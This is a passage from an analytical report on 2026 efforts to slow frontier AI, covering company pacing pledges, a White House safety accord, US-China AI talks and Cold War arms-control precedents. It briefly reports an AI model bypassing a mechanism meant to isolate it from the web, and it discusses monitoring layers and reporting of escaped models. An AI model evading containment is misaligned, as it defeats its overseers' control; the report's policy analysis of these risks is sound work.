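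- Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. His other two steps, limits agreed among companies in democracies and then a global agreement, depended on other people.
- Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.
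- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right."
- Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports.

None of them said how much slower his company would go. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but they do not slow it themselves. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. He was therefore trying to address commercial and international competition at once, and his plan for each needed his rivals' consent.

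### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He also told them to "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic" and accused them of regulatory capture, shaping rules to suit the companies the rules are meant to restrain.

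Sacks had a point about waiting, since competition law may prevent companies from agreeing on a pace but does not stop one company from slowing down by itself. The prospect of losing customers, investors and staff to competitors does stop it, and a government can change that by applying the same limit to all of them. Although Sacks's challenge was a fair test of the companies' sincerity, it was a poor reason for the government to do nothing.

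China's commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, one of the Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times, explained this by saying that once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Amodei had also asked for chip controls in the same essay, which made his proposal easier to read as White House policy.

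Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) returned to the subject on 18 September, accusing the American companies of wanting to preserve their dominance and citing their spending as evidence. Anthropic had agreed to computing deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month and Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. Its plans for a share offering became public the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership.

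These deals do not prove that Amodei was insincere. Pacing as he defines it allows companies to keep training models, and they can also use chips for safety research or to serve customers. But Anthropic has to earn enough to pay for the chips, which makes any long delay more expensive. In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan University objects that testing and audits would burden smaller companies more than the leaders. Amodei has since proposed that his rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would spare most small companies, but not the Chinese developers closest to catching up.

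Sacks and the Global Times each saw the other's country as the rival, but both suspected the companies of wanting protection from competitors. American critics thought those competitors were at home, while Chinese critics thought they were in China. Either suspicion gives a government a reason to reject a slowdown even if it isn't worried about falling behind.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration responded by asking companies to police themselves. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: systems that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks those systems, an independent outside auditor,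 and an independent committee of the board.

The accord does not limit the speed of development or the capability of a model, and it creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories already used several of the accord's practices, which do not always work. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's models had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

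*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies agreed to keep meeting to set safety standards, and the text says that legislation might eventually make sense. The call for slower development had led to this accord within three weeks, but the accord contains nothing about the speed of development.

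### What the companies did next

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their promises about evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations, including METR, that will work inside the company. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

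Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Dozens of technical staff moved from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment and security, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others are following. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The delay in internal use probably slows development more than the pause in releases does.

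The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if AI became uncontrollable after six more generations of models, six waits would give humanity only 84 extra days.

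Even 84 days overstates the delay, because it rests on Häggström's assumption that no progress happens during the wait. Anthropic's researchers would keep working with their older model. If a new model made research 25% faster, they would do 14 days' work during a 14-day wait instead of 17.5. After switching to the new model, they would make up the difference in less than three days. Six waits would therefore delay progress by about 17 days. Even if each new model doubled the speed of research, the total delay would be 42 days.

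Häggström thinks a company that may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects stopping because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a company can set a good example by staying in the lead. He argues that such a company may persuade others to copy its safety practices, but also pushes them to develop superintelligence faster. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

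OpenAI says it has also held back. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which weakened its competitive position somewhat. OpenAI now wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one.

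The companies have found it harder to agree on where to put the thresholds. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure in November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten, on average, has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1.

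Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, but their scores are comparable only if they use the same texts and divide them into pieces in the same way. They also can't tell from a good score whether a model is dangerous, which may be why Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes limits based only partly on perplexity.

### Investors and the pace of development

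Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic went public in November, after warning in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 partly to pressure from investors. But the company's share price was up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. This suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a share that had fallen below its offer price the week before.

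Companies have continued to release new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and by the end of November OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the United Nations panel had estimated in July. Neither figure could yet show the effect of Anthropic's delay, which began in November, because developers take months to train and release a model. Any effect should appear in 2027.

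Outsiders also struggle to tell how much of a delay is real. A company can always say it would otherwise have started sooner, and it may have had technical reasons to wait. Amodei says no security incident forced Anthropic's decision, and the METR staff inside the company can judge better than the public whether he is right.

If the delay is what Amodei says it is, Anthropic has done something close to what it stopped promising to do in February, and without waiting for its competitors. Lotz reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei also thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. An American company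 that slows down alone is therefore likely to lose its place to another American company well before a Chinese one catches up. Congress could prevent that by binding all American developers, without any agreement with Beijing.

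## What Washington and Beijing agreed about AI in 2026

A law binding every American developer would still let Chinese developers catch up, so a slowdown that outlasted the American lead would probably need Beijing's agreement. The two governments have authority over nearly all the companies that build frontier AI, so together they could slow its development even if no other country joined them. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. These meetings are therefore a harder test than the AI summits of the claim that rivalry stops states from slowing AI.

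### Talks under President Biden

Researchers at Fudan University trace the official talks on AI to a meeting between Presidents Xi and Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. American and Chinese officials then met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. There was no second round of talks.

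When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar promise. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint, but it may also prefer to make such promises directly to the United States.

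A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is much easier to make than a promise to slow AI. A government that fears an accidental nuclear war has good reason to keep a person in charge of its own missiles, even if its rival doesn't. The promise does rule out something a state might want, which is a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. But if both states would have kept humans in control anyway, they give up nothing by promising to, and their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on something they wanted to do.

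### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results, including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked about an AI dialogue, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start one, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The ministry's spokesman said the two countries should promote the development of AI as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but neither government mentioned slowing it.

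The two governments were quarrelling about AI at the same time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

Analysts disagreed about how much the Beijing meeting achieved. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. It expected future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Researchers at Fudan University thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left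 unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, said the new channels for dialogue had "uncertain promise".

### Washington in September

Amodei published his call for slower development 12 days before Xi arrived at the White House, and he wanted the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. He told CBS that they should at least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Altman suggested to Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

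Both governments dismissed the idea of a slowdown within two days (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power, and that China didn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

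Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. But he thought any agreement was "a long way" off, because the two countries had not settled basic questions such as which models to test, how to test them, and what role governments should play.

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of broader trade consultations. China's commerce ministry later called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

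At the summit, Trump and Xi approved an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the same two measures but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". It adds that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

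The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry's list does not mention this agreement, and Chinese officials have kept saying "artificial intelligence". This discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to be careful about other commitments that only Washington has reported.

According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries were competitors in AI but had even more room to cooperate, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. In the same account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve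 American leadership.

### What the incident channel might do

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear what kinds of incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

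Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes an agenda for the November exchange. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to comply. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September to discuss such details.

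These rules would make the channel more useful, but also riskier for each government. A government that reports an escaped model reveals that it has a model capable of escaping and that its security has failed. It may prefer to say nothing, especially if the incident happened in a military project. But reports of real incidents could give both governments better evidence of the danger than a chief executive's warnings do. If only one government is worried about frontier AI, this evidence might persuade the other that it would gain from mutual restraint.

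Kratsios wrote after the summit that the United States was committed to talking with China, but that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that the two governments promised for November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

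On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods for pre-release tests would help with one of the basic matters Triolo had found unsettled, but it would not by itself limit how fast either country develops its models.

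Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the White House's wording this way in September. If so, the exchange took place on 19 November between the leaders themselves, but AI was only one subject in a meeting that also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan. Five days later, a photo caption in a Caixin article by Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government seems to have named a delegation or published the results of a separate session.

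### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they held hands and briefly hugged but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

Bessent described the main result on American television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then narrowed this to "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne quotes both statements. Under the first version, a person would have to take part whenever a drone selected a target or an air-defence system fired at a missile. The second would let AI make those decisions alone unless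 they counted as launching a major operation. A commander could satisfy either version by approving an AI's plan without examining it.

In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Bessent's account is still plausible, because Xi accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 and China has promoted "human-centered" military AI. However, both governments included the Lima promise in their written accounts, while the broader military promise comes from an interview with Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

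Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treats this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump described only a shared opinion, and guardrails can't restrain either country until they are defined.

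| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An AI dialogue, according to Bessent, but nothing in the White House's list | An AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel, and an agreement to say "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel |
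| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent, and minimal guardrails, according to Trump | Closer communication about AI's security risks, and human control of AI in general |

The American and Chinese governments' accounts from 2026 agree on how the two will talk to each other. The one specific restriction on the use of AI appears only in the American account.

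### How Trump's position changed

Trump had called fears about AI a hoax in mid-September, but over the following two months he became more willing to accept some restrictions:

- On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).
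- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).
- On 19 November he told other leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's position on the same day.

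Trump expressed both acceptance and rejection of guardrails on 19 November, so he did not simply switch from one view to the other. He may accept a few minimal rules agreed directly with Xi while opposing stronger rules and international bodies. The American government took a similar position at the Delhi summit, where it endorsed a voluntary declaration and rejected global governance.

Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China is direct evidence that rivalry affects American policy. It supports the weak claim about rivalry but not the strong one, because a president who thought rivalry made slowing impossible would have no reason to accept guardrails. But he had also denied that the danger was real, and he objects to regulation in general, so he might have accepted only minimal guardrails even without competition from China.

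### What the two governments might do next

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Their unsettled issues include cuts in import duties and the future of a tariff truce. Stan reports that the host government has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a G20 agreement on it would be surprising. The two leaders could still add to their own arrangements on AI in private talks.

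Analysts who see the September agreements as a foundation mostly point to the value of regular talks. Those cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Abiri now wants the dialogue to consider what developers must do before they release a system. Such a requirement could delay releases, and it could also slow development if it covered models that companies use internally.

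Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the article expected no substantial cooperation soon, though they thought modest steps might lead to closer diplomacy.

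The agreements so far fit Kreps's view, because they have done little to weaken either country's position in the competition over AI. Bessent himself said that the rule about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. A limit on the pace of development would affect that lead directly, and neither government has announced one.

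The two presidents' refusal to pursue a slowdown in September is better evidence that competition stops states from slowing AI than the American refusal to sign the Paris statement, because Amodei had publicly proposed a joint limit. But his proposal came from a company, had no agreed terms, and came with a request for tighter chip controls that Beijing was bound to resent. Neither president has publicly offered to slow his own country's developers if the other does the same. Their meetings therefore show little interest in such a deal, but they don't show how either government would respond to a serious offer from the other.

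## Cases in which rival states limited a weapon or technology

Rival governments have made each other serious offers of restraint before, mostly over nuclear and biological weapons. Several times during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that the other side might keep, so rivalry does not make restraint impossible. Other attempts failed, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one of its main promises.

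| Case | What it limited | Who moved first | How the two sides checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | United States | International inspectors | Never adopted |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests | Soviet Union | No agreed method | Lasted almost three years |
| US renunciation, 1969 | American biological weapons | United States, alone | Public destruction and an invited visit | Still in force |
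| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons everywhere | Britain, which proposed it | No inspections | Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | Missile defences and long-range missile launchers | United States, which proposed talks | Satellites | Defence limits lasted until 2002 |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Mainly short-range nuclear weapons | United States | No agreed method | Large cuts, but no treaty |

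### The Baruch Plan and the test moratorium

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed giving control of the technology to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that this body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted to rely more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no government could veto.

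Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors before the United States gave up its bombs. Moscow proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones before inspections began. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries mistrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from a deal. By the middle of 1946, the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. Rivalry did prevent restraint in this case. The United States and China could have a similar dispute over AI if Washington wanted inspections before it gave up any of its lead and Beijing wanted them afterwards.

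The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little at first under the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, because each had just completed the tests it wanted. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March that it would stop testing, days after finishing its largest test series until then. The announcement put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The United States finished a series of its own that autumn and then stopped too.

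Scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that a system for detecting nuclear tests was feasible, but their governments could not agree on inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would discover that it had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. In December 1959, President Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that its weapons research would continue.

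On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. It exploded the first bomb two days later and carried out 57 tests that year, including one of 50 megatons. Soviet scientists must have prepared for these tests during the moratorium. AI developers could likewise use a pause to collect data, install chips and design the next model, then start training as soon as the pause ended.

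The moratorium still led to a more durable agreement. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to detect them.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, he could do this because the United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence and his science advisers considered biological weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, even though American tests had suggested they could work on a large scale. They were also cheap enough for many other states to copy. Nixon kept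 chemical weapons, which his officials thought more useful.

The US government began destroying its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and publicized the destruction widely. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted facility. The head of a Russian research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. Soviet diplomats nevertheless became more willing to negotiate, and in August 1971 the two countries published identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention.

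The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

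Washington accused Moscow of cheating in the 1980s but did not restart its own offensive programme. This restraint is good evidence against the strong claim that no state will hold back while a rival continues. The weak claim also predicts it, because the United States had little use for the weapons it gave up.

### Limits on missiles and the withdrawals of 1991

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that mattered much more to them. One agreement allowed each country only two sites for defending against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. A country whose missile defences could block retaliation would find it safer to attack first, so its rival would want more missiles to get through.

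Both governments also had selfish reasons to agree. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon's administration used the missile-defence treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance of world politics. Washington and Beijing might likewise accept limits on frontier AI partly to keep other countries from catching up.

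In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, and each could count the other's silos by satellite. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit satellites with the agreement's success, since a similar proposal had failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough. Another possible explanation is that the Soviets had caught up in long-range missiles by 1972. In 1964 the United States had several times as many, so a freeze would have kept the Soviets far behind.

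The freeze applied to launchers but not to warheads, so both countries fitted more warheads to each missile. Developers could respond similarly to a limit on the compute used to train AI by putting more effort into better algorithms.

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals without a treaty. A failed coup in Moscow that August raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from ships, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

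Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes the promises as politically binding but impossible to verify. Rivals can therefore sometimes restrain themselves without a way to check on each other. But conditions were unusually good, because the Cold War was ending, both armed forces had finished modernising, and both governments wanted to save money. A Soviet official estimated the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier, so he had reason to expect a good response.

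Gorbachev had been less successful in 1985, when he stopped nuclear tests and invited Washington to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration never joined. American officials thought that the Soviet Union had just finished the tests it needed, and the United States was still developing new weapons. Bidgood and Revill suggest that a state is more likely to get a response if it briefs its rival privately first, takes steps that are costly and hard to reverse, and acts when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. An American offer to slow AI would not meet the first of these conditions if Beijing learned of it from a speech.

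### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman think states make so few arms-control agreements partly because inspections may reveal information that would help a rival win a war. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state. The usual explanation is that states fear their rivals will cheat by arming in secret, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because a state can remove that fear by admitting inspectors.

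Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the dockyards. They could not agree to limit military aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how poorly prepared it was for war.

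Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s for a similar reason. By then it had dismantled its banned weapons programmes, but the office responsible for hiding them also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspecting that office could have revealed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

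Coe and Vaynman also work out when a deal can survive without inspectors. In each period, a state that cheats has a probability λ of completing its new weapon. If it doesn't, its rival has a probability τ of noticing the attempt. Cheating costs k. Completing the weapon makes the cheat better off by G than if its rival had caught and punished it. S is the total value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal is possible if

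[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose that S is 2 and k is 0.2. These are invented numbers, but they show how much speed matters:

| Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of success per period (λ) | Share of failed attempts the rival must notice (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | At least 33% |
| 30 | 10% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 30 | 1% | At least 4% |

Battleships resemble the last row, because a state that secretly started building one would need years to finish it. An AI project that might produce a decisive advantage within months would be closer to the second row, where a state that cheats has a good chance of succeeding before anyone can respond.

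### How AI compares

Scholars draw several conditions for restraint from cases like these. AI meets some of them partly, but none fully:

| Condition | Evidence from history | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States give up little of military value | Present in 1969 | Poor, except for AI that nobody can control |
| Violations are visible | Present in 1972 for missiles, absent for biological weapons | Poor for software, fair for large data centres |
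| Civilian and military uses are separate | Present for battleships, absent for aircraft | Poor |
| Rivals are roughly equal and no longer modernising | Present in 1991, absent in 1946 | Mixed on equality, poor on modernising |
| A crisis gives both sides the same fear | Present in 1963 and 1991 | Weak but growing |
| Leaders can deliver at home | Present in 1969 and 1991 | Mixed |

*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on most of them. One reason is that no other technology would make up for falling behind in AI, whereas the United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a state that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but nobody yet knows where the military value of better AI would level off.

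However, states would lose less by slowing AI than by giving it up. If both sides slowed equally, each would keep its existing systems and its relative position. Both would have to wait longer for AI's economic benefits, a real disadvantage that missile limits hardly had.

Violations would be hard to see because satellites can't photograph a new training method. Large data centres are easier to find, but an observer can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors might be able to find out, but their access to a developer's computers could expose model weights, research methods or military work, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

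Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, as civilian and military aircraft were between the wars. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military competition in such technologies without losing their civilian benefits. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because of this difficulty and because AI has so many uses across the economy. A limit on only the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips, would have better prospects.

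American and Chinese models are only months apart, but the gap in chips is much wider. A cap on compute set at the American level would barely restrain China, while an equal percentage cut would preserve China's disadvantage. AI is also improving too quickly to be near the end of a modernisation cycle. Bidgood and Revill think unilateral restraint may be more viable once development has levelled off, so states may find it hardest to slow AI during rapid progress.

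No AI accident has frightened rival governments as the Cuban missile crisis did. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that would normally seem extreme can gain considerable support in a crisis, although that support may be insincere or short-lived. After Hiroshima, governments knew what an atomic bomb could do. The danger of losing control of AI is less obvious, and governments may have to act before they have seen an example.

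### Companies, changing intentions and danger to the builder

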